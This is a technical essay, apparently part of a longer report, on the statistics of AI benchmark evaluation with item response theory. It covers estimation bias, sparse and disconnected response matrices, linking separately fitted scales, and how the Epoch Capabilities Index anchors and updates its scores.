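Random-effects theory assumes that the agents are independent draws from one population, and its guarantees improve as the number of agents grows. Evaluators rarely choose AI systems this way. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 well-known language models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of the HarmBench safety benchmark, used 81 models and 398 items. OpenAI made 21 of the models and Anthropic made 11, together about 40% of the set.

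Agents from one developer may share training data and methods, and one may be a modified copy of another. If an evaluator includes ten near-copies of an agent, a random-effects model treats them as ten independent draws, although they provide little more information about the population than one. They also create a peak in the ability distribution that reflects the evaluator's selection. A fixed-effects model makes no assumption about how abilities are distributed, so similar abilities among related agents are not a problem. But if related agents also make the same mistakes on particular items, their answers are not independent given ability, and both kinds of model are wrong.

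*Artificiality's First Exam* objects to item response theory in general because the item parameters depend on the set of agents. Part of this dependence is a matter of units, because standardizing abilities on a different set of agents only shifts and stretches the scale.

The objection is more serious when the model fits badly. A 2PL curve estimated from weak systems may then be wrong for strong ones, and no change of units will fix it. Assuming a normal population can cause a similar problem, since the direction and size of the error may depend on the mix of agents.

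### Parameters that multiply with the data

Joint maximum likelihood treats every ability as a constant and chooses all the abilities and item parameters together to make the observed answers as probable as possible. In 1948, the statisticians Neyman and Scott described a problem that affects this method. If every new observation unit has its own unknown parameter, errors in those "incidental" parameters can bias the estimates of the parameters that all units share. The bias may never disappear, even when the shared parameters are identified.

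A simple example is a Rasch model with two items, of difficulty 0 and 1, which a very large number of agents each answer once. Agents that pass both or neither get infinite ability estimates and provide no information about the difference in difficulty. Among those that pass exactly one, 73% pass the easier item, because the probability is σ(1) at every ability.

Joint maximum likelihood places each of these agents halfway between the two estimated difficulties. If the estimated gap is d, such an agent passes the easier item with probability σ(d/2). This matches the observed 73% when d/2 = 1, so the estimated gap is 2, twice the true value. Adding agents doesn't remove this error, because each one adds two answers and another unknown ability.

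The gap is still identified, because taking the log-odds of 73% recovers its correct value of 1. Marginal maximum likelihood also avoids the bias if the assumed population is right, because it averages over the abilities instead of estimating each one.

Longer tests also reduce the bias. For a Rasch test with M items, joint maximum likelihood inflates gaps in difficulty by a factor of approximately M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two items and 1.002 for 500. Haberman proved in 1977 that the method is consistent for the Rasch model if the numbers of agents and items both grow, under a mild condition on their relative rates.

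Joint estimation can be much faster, too. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) compared a constrained version of it with marginal maximum likelihood on simulated tests that measured two abilities. With 5,000 people and 500 items, the constrained version took a median of 80 seconds, while marginal maximum likelihood took more than 2,000. These simulations had at least ten people per item, which is very different from most AI evaluations.

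### When the items outnumber the agents

Ability and difficulty enter the Rasch formula in the same way apart from sign, so the same bias appears when we exchange agents and items. Suppose two agents whose abilities differ by 1 each answer 10,000 items once. Each item adds an unknown difficulty but only two answers. Joint maximum likelihood will estimate an ability gap close to 2, and another million items will not correct it. By the same approximation as before, with 12 agents the estimated ability gaps would still be about 9% too large.

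Marginal maximum likelihood doesn't remove this problem, because it averages over the abilities but still estimates separate parameters for each item. On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, the 2PL has 24,064 item parameters. Each new item adds two parameters but only one answer from each agent.

An evaluator can instead treat the abilities as constants and the item difficulties as random draws, then average over the items. The mixed models in NIST's report can do this. The random-draw assumption is often easier to defend for items than for AI systems, particularly if the benchmark's developers sampled or generated the items from a larger pool.

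Under the Rasch model, comparing two agents, A and B, doesn't require an assumption about the population of agents or the population of items. We can ignore the items that both pass or both fail. On each remaining item, the odds that A is the one that passed are exp(θ_A − θ_B), whatever the item's difficulty. If A alone passes 146 items and B alone passes 54, the estimated gap is log(146/54) = 0.99. The method does require all items to have the same discrimination.

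Repeated runs also help. If an evaluator runs each of two agents ten times per item, each difficulty estimate uses 20 answers instead of two, so the incidental-parameter bias becomes much smaller. The repeated answers must vary independently, because a system that always gives the same answer provides no new information after the first run.

A wide response matrix gives unequal amounts of information about agents and items. One answer carries p(1 − p) units of Fisher information about a Rasch parameter, which is at most 0.25. The standard error of any unbiased estimate from n single answers is therefore at least 2/√n in large samples, even if everything else is known. The table applies this formula to four sets of results. Two come from *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, and one comes from *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*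 (2026), which fitted item response models to 12 selected language models.

| Results | Agents | Items | Smallest standard error, difficulty | Smallest standard error, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, *Your Benchmark* | 12 | 500 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| HarmBench audit | 81 | 398 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| MATH-500, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* | 140 | 500 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| MMLU-Pro, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* | 2,211 | 12,032 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

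With 12 agents, the estimated difficulty of a single item has a standard error of more than half a unit even in the best case, while each agent's ability may be estimated fairly precisely. In practice the standard errors for difficulty are larger, especially for items that nearly all agents pass or fail. The 2PL also estimates a discrimination for each item. If every agent above some ability passes an item and every agent below it fails, a pattern that arises easily with 12 agents, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite.

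*Your Benchmark* nevertheless concludes that 12 models are enough for stable difficulty estimates. It removed one model at a time, refitted the items and compared the new difficulties with the originals. On every benchmark, the average correlation was at least 0.97. But each refit reuses the data from all but one model. If all items were equally difficult and we measured difficulty by the pass rate among 12 equally able agents, the differences between items would be only noise, yet the expected correlation after removing one agent would be about √(11/12) ≈ 0.96. Comparing difficulties estimated from two separate sets of agents would be a much stronger test.

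### Simulations shaped like AI benchmarks

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied these problems in 18,000 simulation conditions. They simulated response matrices under three common item response models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks. Since they knew the true parameters, they could check how well each estimation method recovered them.

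They compared four estimators. Marginal maximum likelihood works as described above. Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many samples from the posterior distribution of the parameters. *Variational Item Response Theory* (2020) explains that the computation this requires grows at least in proportion to the number of unknown parameters. Variational inference is usually faster because it replaces the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, adjusted to match it as closely as possible. The last estimator, which Jiang and colleagues call pseudo-Siamese, uses a neural network to estimate the abilities and item parameters.

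Jiang and colleagues found that the classical estimators could become infeasible to run on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could finish but could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI systems or when abilities were not normally distributed. The simulated answers followed item response models, so the unreliable results weren't caused by AI systems behaving in ways such models can't describe.

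Similar computing problems occur with real data. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework* fitted the 2PL to six benchmark suites from the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, each with 2,211 language models. The R package mirt, which uses marginal maximum likelihood, converged on the suites with 541 and 756 items but failed on the other four, which had between 1,192 and 12,032 items. The paper attributes the failures to badly conditioned data, such as items with nearly constant answers, so the number of items may not be the only cause. In the paper's simulations, the variational package py-irt was substantially less accurate than the other methods.

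The paper's own method converged on all six suites and ran 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest competing method. It treats abilities as constants and estimates them together with the item parameters, so it may have incidental-parameter bias. With more than 2,000 agents and at least 541 items, that bias is probably small. The method could be much less accurate with only 12 agents, even if it converged.

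None of these failures shows that the model is unidentified. An estimator can miss the true parameters of an identified model because it has too little data, assumes the wrong population or stops at a poor solution. To diagnose a particular evaluation, an evaluator can apply the rank test from the section on difficulty and discrimination to a fixed-effects fit. If the rank is too low, the model needs another constraint or a different test design. If the rank is full, the evaluator can simulate answers from the fitted parameters, using the same numbers of agents and items, and fit the model again. If the new fit recovers the known parameters poorly, the problem is probably the estimator or the amount of data. The evaluator should also simulate clustered or lopsided abilities, because simulating only normally distributed ones can't show how much the fit depends on assuming normality.

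## Can agents that took different items be compared?

AI systems often have results on different items. Evaluators may not run a new system on an old benchmark, and an old system may no longer be available to run on a new one. Whether an evaluator can still compare two such systems depends on which cells of the response matrix are filled.

### The response matrix as a graph

The matrix can be drawn as a graph with a point for each agent and each item. A line, called an edge, joins an agent to an item if the matrix contains that agent's response to that item. The graph is connected if a path of edges leads from any point to any other. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that in the Rasch model, all the agents are comparable if and only if the graph is connected, leaving aside any items that nobody took.

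To see why a path is enough, suppose that A and B took item 1, and B and C took item 2. Each filled cell gives a log-odds, ηᵢⱼ = θᵢ − bⱼ. Subtracting B's log-odds on item 1 from A's removes the difficulty and leaves A's lead over B. Item 2 gives B's lead over C in the same way, and adding the two leads gives

θ_A − θ_C = (η_A1 − η_B1) + (η_B2 − η_C2)

Every term on the right comes from a filled cell, even though A and C share no items. A longer path only adds more differences of the same kind.

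If no path leads from A to C, we can add a constant k to the abilities and difficulties of all the agents and items that a path from A can reach. No filled cell links this group to an agent or item outside it, because a path from A could then reach that agent or item too. The shift therefore changes both parameters of a filled cell by k or changes neither, so the success probability in every filled cell stays the same. But A's lead over C changes by k, so it is not identified.

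Chen, Li and colleagues applied the Rasch model to votes in the US Senate, with senators as agents, bills as items and conservatism in place of ability. The model can compare Marco Rubio and Judd Gregg, who never served at the same time, because senators with overlapping terms connect them.

### Two separate blocks

In the next example, agents A and B took only items 1 and 2, while C and D took only items 3 and 4. The second column adds 3 to the abilities of C and D and to the difficulties of items 3 and 4.

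| | Original values | 3 added to the second block |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of A, B | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Difficulties of items 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Abilities of C, D | 0, −0.5 | 3, 2.5 |
| Difficulties of items 3, 4 | −1, −0.5 | 2, 2.5 |
| A's pass rates on items 1, 2 | 73%, 50% | 73%, 50% |
| B's pass rates on items 1, 2 | 50%, 27% | 50%, 27% |
| C's pass rates on items 3, 4 | 73%, 62% | 73%, 62% |
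| D's pass rates on items 3, 4 | 62%, 50% | 62%, 50% |
| Ranking | A, B, C, D | C, D, A, B |

Both agents in the first block rank above both agents in the second under the original values, and below them after the shift. The differences within each block stay the same, with A still 1 above B and C still 0.5 above D. An evaluator could run D on item 1 to choose between the columns. D would pass 18% of the time if the first column is right and 82% if the second is.

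### A ranking that comes from the penalty

Many programs add a ridge penalty, a term that grows with the squares of the parameters and pulls them towards zero. A normal prior centred on zero has the same effect on their most probable values. With either one, the program will print a single ranking of A, B, C and D.

Suppose there are so many runs that the fit reproduces every pass rate almost exactly. The data then fix the gaps within each block, but every shift of one block against the other has the same likelihood. The best fit is simply the one with the smallest penalty. A sum of squares is smallest when the numbers average zero, so the result depends on which parameters the penalty covers:

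| Penalty on | A, B | C, D | Printed ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.25, −0.25 | A, C, D, B |
| Difficulties | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.75, 0.25 | C, A, D, B |

The first penalty in effect assumes that the two groups of agents are equally able on average, while the second assumes that the two sets of items are equally hard.

Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a help page for the Rasch program Facets, suggests making one of these assumptions openly. An analyst can reasonably treat the tasks as equally hard if their designers intended them to be, or the groups as equally able if people were assigned to tasks more or less at random. The second justification will seldom hold for AI systems, since developers usually choose which benchmark results to publish.

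The rest of the output may not reveal the problem. In the help page's example, two students in one block have abilities of 0.09 and −2.25, and a student in another block has −0.45. The first student is 2.34 above the second, but the printed lead of 0.54 over the third is only one of infinitely many values that fit the data equally well. According to the documentation for Winsteps, a program related to Facets, disconnection doesn't affect the standard errors or the fit statistics, so an evaluator can't use them to detect it. Both programs search for disconnected blocks, and Facets labels them, but Winsteps can be set to skip the search, as *SUBSETS= perform subset detection = Yes* describes.

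### How many cells can be empty?

A connected graph of N agents and M items needs only N + M − 1 edges. For 100 agents and 1,000 items, that is 1,099 of the 100,000 possible edges, or 1.1%.

If cells are filled at random, an agent may end up with no items. Suppose there are r agents and r items, and each cell is filled with probability p. The expected number of agents without items is about r·exp(−rp), which falls below 1 once p exceeds log r / r. With 1,000 agents and 1,000 items, this threshold is about 0.7%, or an average of about seven items per agent.

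Peng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model*, show that a share of this order is enough. If p is at least a sufficiently large constant times log r / r, the maximum-likelihood estimates exist and are unique with probability approaching 1 as r grows. The earlier theory of Chen, Li and colleagues required p to be well above √(log r / r), which is 8% for 1,000 agents. Very sparse matrices occur in practice. Peng and colleagues mention an education dataset of 393,656 students and 10,000 questions, with only 2.6% of the cells filled.

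Estimates can exist without being accurate. Peng and colleagues bound the largest squared error by a multiple of log r / (rp). This bound stays constant as r grows if p is a fixed multiple of log r / r, and it shrinks to zero only if the number of items per agent, rp, grows faster than log r. The theorem also assumes that the numbers of agents and items grow in proportion and that abilities and difficulties stay within a limited range, so it gives little assurance that estimates for 12 AI systems on 500 items are accurate.

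The empty cells in a leaderboard are not random either. Chen, Li and colleagues allow fixed patterns of empty cells, and tested one in which each of five groups of agents took two of four blocks of items. With 5,000 agents and 200 items, their 95% intervals contained the true values close to 95% of the time. But the theory requires that the answers do not depend on which cells are empty. If developers publish only the runs that went well, the results will be biased even if the graph is connected.

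When the latent-trait model holds, it can rank agents much more accurately than averaging their scores does. In a wider grid of simulations than the ones described earlier, Kang found that the rank correlation between average scores and true ability fell as low as 0.242 when cells were missing in a biased pattern. The rank correlation between latent-trait estimates and true ability never fell below 0.993.

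A graph can also be connected through a single agent-item pair. If only D's runs on item 1 join the two blocks in the example, all the information about the shift between the blocks comes from those runs. After n of them, the standard error of the shift is at least 2/√n, by the same formula as for single items and agents. Reducing it to 0.1 takes at least 400 runs of D on item 1, no matter how many runs the evaluator has inside each block.

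### Identified abilities without finite estimates

A connected graph makes the abilities identified, but a particular set of results may still have no maximum-likelihood estimate, depending on which agents passed which items. Each pass can be drawn as an arrow from the agent to the item, and each failure as an arrow from the item to the agent. Repeated runs can produce arrows in both directions. In the Rasch model, finite and unique estimates exist exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that every point can be reached from every other by following the arrows.

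Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957 found the condition for contests between pairs of players. Fischer's *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum-Likelihood Estimates in the Rasch Model* (1981) gives the corresponding condition for tests with missing answers. The two problems are the same because a Rasch test can be treated as a tournament in which every contest is between an agent and an item.

Suppose the points divide into two sets, with arrows leading from the first set to the second but none leading back, so that the first set won every contest between them. Raising all the abilities and difficulties in the first set by the same amount makes those wins more probable and leaves every other result as probable as before. A larger increase always fits the results better, so no finite estimate fits best.

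An agent that passes all its items forms such a set on its own. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% on each of 20 items will pass all 20 in 36% of evaluations, and its estimated ability will then be infinite. With ten runs per item, the chance of a perfect record falls to about 0.004%. Running the same agents on the same items more times therefore solves this problem, but it cannot connect a disconnected graph.

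The same failure can occur with whole groups. Suppose old AI systems took only an old benchmark, while new systems took both that benchmark and a new one. The old items connect the design, but if the new systems pass all of them, no arrow leads from the old systems and items to the new ones, and the estimated lead of the new systems is infinite. A saturated benchmark is therefore a poor way to compare generations of systems, even if every system has taken it.

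*Fair Grading Algorithms for Randomized Exams* (Chen, Hartline and Zoeter, 2023) addresses this problem in exams that give each student a random set of questions. Within a strongly connected group, the method uses maximum-likelihood estimates. If a path of arrows leads from a student to a question but none leads back, it predicts that the student would certainly pass. In the paper's example, one student passed one of two questions, so simple averaging predicts a 50% chance of passing a third. Everyone who took the third question passed it, including two students who had failed a question that this student passed. The method therefore predicts a certain pass. A prediction above 50% seems right, but certainty seems too confident for so few answers.

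They also simulated 35 students who each answered 10 random questions from a bank of 22. Simple averaging gave the unluckiest student an expected grade about 13 percentage points away from their expected score on the full bank. Their method reduced this gap to about 1.6 points. As in Kang's simulations, the answers came from the model that the method assumes.

Limiting the size of the parameters also guarantees finite estimates, as Bong and Rinaldo (2022) note in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*. The value reported for an undefeated agent then depends on the limit, just as it depends on the prior in a Bayesian fit. This is less serious than in the two-block example, because a perfect record is evidence of high ability and further runs will eventually outweigh the prior.

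In the 2PL, estimated discriminations can also grow without bound. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the 2PL to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that fits without priors were usually unstable. They split the models in half and selected the 25 items with the highest estimated discriminations in one half. On the AdvBench benchmark, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other half. With priors on the item parameters, the figure was 68%.

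### Joining separate fits

An evaluator may fit each batch of responses separately and then link the results, instead of fitting all the responses together. Van der Linden and Barrett explain why linking is necessary even when both fits use the same constraints. If each fit gives its own agents a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then 0 is the average ability of a different group in each fit.

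The simulated tests from the section on guessing show the effect. They shared 20 items, but the second group of test takers had higher average ability and varied less than the first. One shared item had an estimated discrimination of 2.61 and a difficulty of −0.84 in the first fit, but 2.16 and −1.73 in the second. It looked easier in the second fit because the average test taker was stronger.

To find the link, write the second fit's parameters with primes. An agent's chance of passing the item must be the same on both scales, so the formulas for equivalent values of the 2PL apply:

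θ′ = uθ + v,  b′ = ub + v,  a′ = a/u

Solving the last two for the unknown constants gives

u = a/a′,  v = b′ − ub

For the item above, u = 2.61/2.16 = 1.21 and v = −1.73 + 1.21 × 0.84 = −0.71. An agent with ability 1 on the first scale therefore has ability of about 0.50 on the second.

One shared item is enough in principle unless its discrimination is zero, because then a and a′ are both zero and their ratio is undefined. Two shared items with different difficulties also give u without using the discriminations, as the ratio of the two gaps in difficulty.

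A single shared agent is not enough for the 2PL. If its ability is 0.5 in the first fit and 1.1 in the second, then 0.5u + v = 1.1, which holds for u = 1 and v = 0.6 but also for u = 2 and v = 0.1. Another agent with ability 1.5 in the first fit would have ability 2.1 on the second scale under the first solution and 3.1 under the second. Two shared agents of different ability determine both u and v, because u is the difference between their abilities in the second fit divided by the difference in the first. If the two are equally able, the second agent gives the same equation as the first. In the Rasch model u is 1, so one shared agent or one shared item is enough, which agrees with the graph condition.

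These counts assume that each fit is identified on its own up to a shift and a stretch. When the filled cells form a less regular pattern, an evaluator can check those cells with the Jacobian rank test from the section on difficulty and discrimination.

Van der Linden and Barrett also claim that when software reports slopes and intercepts, linking requires both shared agents and shared items. The claim rests on the same assumption as their theorem about guessing parameters, which intercepts violate. If an item has slope α and intercept β, substituting the formula for ability gives

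α′ = α/u,  β′ = β − αv/u

One shared item with a nonzero slope therefore still determines both constants, with u = α/α′ and v = (β − β′)/α′.

### Estimating the link

Every shared item would give the same u and v if the parameters were known exactly. In the simulation they were estimated, and the 20 shared items gave values of u from 1.11 to 1.50 and of v from −1.02 to −0.44. Van der Linden and Barrett compared three ways of combining such values across items.

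The mean/sigma method uses only the difficulties. It sets u to the ratio of their standard deviations in the two fits and chooses v to match their means. The mean/mean method sets u from the ratio of the mean discriminations. The precision-weighted method computes u and v for each item, then averages them, giving more weight to the items estimated more precisely.

| Method | u (standard error) | v (standard error) |
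|---|---|---|
| Precision-weighted | 1.226 (0.026) | −0.684 (0.023) |
| Mean/mean | 1.237 (0.027) | −0.706 (0.078) |
| Mean/sigma | 1.197 (0.118) | −0.696 (0.084) |

The precision-weighted standard errors were nearly stable after about five items. For the other two methods, adding the eleventh and twelfth items increased some standard errors. Those items had low discriminations, so their difficulties were poorly estimated, and both methods gave them full weight.

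Even the smallest standard errors in the table may be too small. The simulation's settings imply a true u of 1.33 if the stated spreads of ability are standard deviations, or 1.15 if they are variances. Both values are more than two standard errors from 1.226. One possible reason is that the precision-weighted formula treats the items' errors as independent, although items from the same fit can share errors.

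The Stocking–Lord method compares response curves instead of parameters. It chooses u and v to make the expected total scores on the shared items as similar as possible between the two fits across a range of abilities. This helps when an item's curve is nearly flat, because its estimated difficulty can differ by thousands between fits while the curve barely changes. Such an item could badly distort a mean/sigma link but would have little effect on a Stocking–Lord link.

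*IRT Equating using mirt* describes two alternatives that don't require u or v. In anchored calibration, the analyst fixes the shared items' parameters at their estimates from the first fit when running the second. This treats the estimates as exact, so the second fit's ordinary standard errors leave out the uncertainty in them. In joint calibration, also called concurrent calibration, the analyst fits all the responses at once, with one set of parameters for each shared item.

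Joint calibration uses all the information in the responses, but it requires the original item-level data and assumes that each shared item behaves identically in every batch. If the model treats abilities as random draws, it should allow each batch its own population. Otherwise, it may wrongly assume that old and new systems are equally able on average. If the batches have no agents or items in common, the two-block problem remains.

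### How linking error reaches every agent

An agent from the first fit has linked ability uθ + v, so its linking error is θ times the error in u, plus the error in v. The error in v shifts every agent from the first fit by the same amount relative to those from the second, so averaging over 50 agents from the first fit does not reduce it. The error in u stretches or shrinks the gaps between agents from the first fit. For two of these agents whose abilities differ by 2, it adds a standard error of 0.24 to the linked gap under mean/sigma and 0.05 under precision weighting.

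Linking error cannot change the order of agents within a batch as long as u is positive, but it can change the order across batches. Suppose one agent has ability 1 in the first fit and another has 0.60 in the second. The precision-weighted link puts the first agent at 0.54, just behind the second. If the errors in u and v are uncorrelated, linking error alone gives this 0.06 gap a standard error of 0.035. Under mean/sigma, the standard error would be 0.145, and the order would be very uncertain. Uncertainty in the two ability estimates adds to these errors.

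Errors also accumulate when an evaluator links a series of tests, each to the next. Even if every u is known, four independent links, each with a standard error of 0.08 in v, give a standard error of 0.16 between the first test and the last.

Repeating the linking many times is one way to carry this uncertainty into the final results. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) does this for the Duolingo English Test, whose item bank is too large and changes too often to refit conveniently. The researchers fitted four quarterly batches separately, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test takers. They computed u and v for each of 200 posterior draws and applied them only to that draw, so the spread of the linked values includes the uncertainty of the link.

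Combining the four results required another correction. Each quarterly fit includes a prior, so multiplying the four posteriors counts prior information four times and makes the results look too precise. Jewsbury and colleagues removed the four priors and put back one.

They then compared the results with a joint fit of all four quarters. The difficulty estimates correlated at 0.998 and the logarithms of the discriminations at 0.991. The estimated uncertainties agreed somewhat less well, with correlations of 0.970 and 0.920. The comparison left out the 1.9% of item parameters for which the computation had not converged. These results show that careful linking can come close to a joint fit when the batches share a great many items, but a handful of shared items would leave u and v much less certain.

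The quarterly links also did not require every shared item to behave the same way over time. Jewsbury and colleagues dropped the shared items that fitted a provisional link worst and used a matching criterion that limits the influence of the remaining outliers. The shared items then have to be stable only as a set, but even this condition can fail if many of them favour the same group of agents.

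## How do published AI capability scales fix and link their units?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organization Epoch AI, rates AI systems on a single scale, even if they were tested on different benchmarks. It uses the model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. This model is the 2PL with whole benchmarks as items and average scores as responses, and it does not determine the scale's origin or unit. Epoch AI has changed how it fixes them since the paper appeared, and its choices affect the error bars and what happens when new results arrive.

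### Parameters and data in the first fit

The paper fitted its model to 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks. Each system has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which makes 179 + 2 × 38 = 255 parameters. Fixing the origin and unit by convention leaves 253 free, so there are about five scores per free parameter.

Coverage is thinner in places than this average suggests. The scores fill only 19% of the table, and a system needed only four to be included in the fit. The difficulty of new benchmarks is especially hard to estimate because most systems score near zero on them. A score of 2% corresponds to log-odds of −3.9, which places the benchmark 3.9 units above the system if the benchmark's slope is 1, but only 1.95 units above it if the slope is 2. Low scores alone provide little information about the slope. According to the paper, its difficulty estimates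 for the newest benchmarks are probably too high.

### WinoGrande as the yardstick

To fix the unit, the paper set the slope of WinoGrande, a 2019 commonsense reasoning benchmark, to 1. After the fit, it shifted all capabilities and difficulties so that WinoGrande had difficulty 0. A system's capability is therefore its predicted log-odds on WinoGrande. GPT-4's capability of 1.60 corresponds to a predicted score of 83%, and GPT-5's 2.65 to 93%.

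The unit therefore depends on a single slope. If new data made WinoGrande look 10% steeper relative to the other benchmarks, every gap between systems would grow by 10%, including gaps between systems that were never tested on it. WinoGrande is also so easy that it can't separate recent systems. According to the paper, o1 and o3 would likely both score very high on it, so the evidence for a gap between them must come from other benchmarks.

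The fit also included a ridge penalty with a strength of 0.1. During fitting, the fixed slope sets the unit and the penalty sets the origin. The penalty also changes the gaps between systems, because it pulls systems with few scores towards zero more strongly than systems with many.

As a rough illustration, suppose that all slopes are 1, the difficulties are known, the scores are near 50% and the penalty is 0.1 times the squared capability. The penalty shrinks an estimate based on four scores by 29% and one based on 20 scores by 7%. Steeper benchmarks would reduce both figures. Moving the origin to WinoGrande afterwards does not undo the shrinkage.

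### Two AI systems as anchors

The published index uses two systems instead of a benchmark to set its scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and a straight line through these two points gives every other score:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Claude) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Claude)

In the paper, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a difference of 0.84. The same two models are 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit on the WinoGrande scale equals 20/0.84 = 23.8 ECI points. The table converts some of the paper's estimates to ECI points and compares them with scores Epoch AI published later, on its *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Oct 2024)* page and in its analysis of reasoning models.

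| System | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI | Later published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 133.8 | 134 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The last two columns differ slightly because the data behind the index changed. The two anchors need clearly different capabilities. The paper gives o3 and Grok 4 the same capability, 2.51, so using them as anchors would mean dividing by zero. If the anchors were nearly equal, a small error in either one would stretch or shrink the whole scale.

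On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI replaced the earlier fit with a Bayesian one. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between systems.

Epoch AI kept the formula for the expected score, μ, but now treats each observed score as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers the range between 0 and 1. The standard deviation around μ is 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)), where σ differs between benchmarks. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50% and 4.4 points at 95%.

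Capabilities and difficulties have flat priors from −50 to 50. The difficulties must sum to zero, which fixes the origin, and the slopes must multiply to one, which fixes the unit. The software draws samples from the posterior and rescales each one separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

After this conversion, the first two constraints no longer affect the published scores. Adding a constant to every raw capability leaves both differences in the ECI formula unchanged, and multiplying every raw capability by a constant multiplies both differences by that constant. A nearly flat benchmark, like the earlier example with a discrimination of 0.001, can therefore stretch the raw scale without stretching the published one. The raw constraints are still useful because they keep the sampler from moving between equivalent values.

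### Error bars measured from the anchors

The two anchor systems have no error bars because their scores are the same in every sample. The uncertainty about them appears instead in the scores of all the other systems, as it does whenever an agent's ability is fixed.

For example, suppose that the raw capabilities of the two anchors and a third system have independent errors, each with a standard deviation worth 1 ECI point. Let r be the third system's position on the line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (r = 0) to GPT-5 (r = 1). For small errors, the standard deviation of its published score is approximately

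√(1 + (1 − r)² + r²)

| Published score | r | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | −1 | 2.4 |
| 140 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 160 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 174 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The error bars are narrowest midway between the anchors and widen in both directions, even though the data measure all these systems equally well. If GPT-5's raw capability is off by one point, the score of a system at 174 shifts by 2.2 points. Real errors are neither equal nor independent, so the actual pattern will be less regular.

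Separate error bars can also exaggerate the uncertainty about which of two recent systems is ahead. In the same example, scores of 170 and 172 have standard deviations of 2.4 and 2.6. If their errors were independent, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of 3.6. It is actually 1.4, because errors in the anchors move both scores almost equally.

With the Bayesian fit, one can avoid this mistake by counting how often each system scores higher across the posterior samples. The count doesn't depend on the choice of anchors, as long as GPT-5 scores above Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every sample.

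Such comparisons matter because the leading systems often have close scores. In June 2026, the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. A one-point lead is small compared with the intervals that Epoch AI gave for earlier systems under the old method, such as o3's 90% interval of 145.3 to 148.5. But overlapping intervals don't establish whether the difference between two systems is reliable, since some of the error may be common to both.

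The beta distribution used here cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI raises scores below 0.001 to 0.001 and lowers scores above 0.999 to 0.999. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) criticizes the index for depending on this choice.

Under this formula, the choice of limit can matter. Suppose that σ = 0.1 and a system has a perfect score. The likelihood ratio favouring an expected score of 99% over one of 95% is about nine times as large with a limit of 0.999 as with a limit of 0.99. Epoch AI includes only systems with at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which reduces the effect of this choice, but it keeps those systems' extreme scores too.

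### Comparing one release with the next

Epoch AI fits all the results together, so a new release can change a system's score even if nobody has retested that system. Every release keeps the same two systems at 130 and 150. This links successive releases in the same way that two shared agents link two separate fits, and the link is only as reliable as the estimates for those two systems.

Suppose a system has a raw capability of 3.49, which corresponds to 170 on the index. In the next release, new benchmark results raise GPT-5's raw capability from 2.65 to 2.70 and change nothing else. The system's score falls to 167.8, although the evidence about it has not changed.

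The index has grown from the paper's 38 benchmarks to 59, and according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* page, 264 systems now have scores. Epoch AI says it may revisit the two calibration points, which would change the meaning of every number on the scale.

A change of method can have a similar effect. *The Epoch Brief* reported a score of 166 for Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) and 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on November 11, a week after the switch to the Bayesian model (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The eight-point difference may reflect both a real improvement and the new method. Comparing both systems' scores from the same release would isolate the improvement.

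Individual benchmarks also change. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, reviewers found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI therefore treats 57% as the highest possible score on those tiers. This turns a raw score of 40% into 70% and raises its log-odds from −0.41 to 0.86. Epoch AI also rescales scores to correct for guessing, so a score of 25% on four-option questions becomes zero.

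The corrected first version and the new second version enter the fit as separate benchmarks. If a system has scores on both, Epoch AI uses only the score on the second. No system in the fit therefore has scores on both versions, so they are linked only through other benchmarks.

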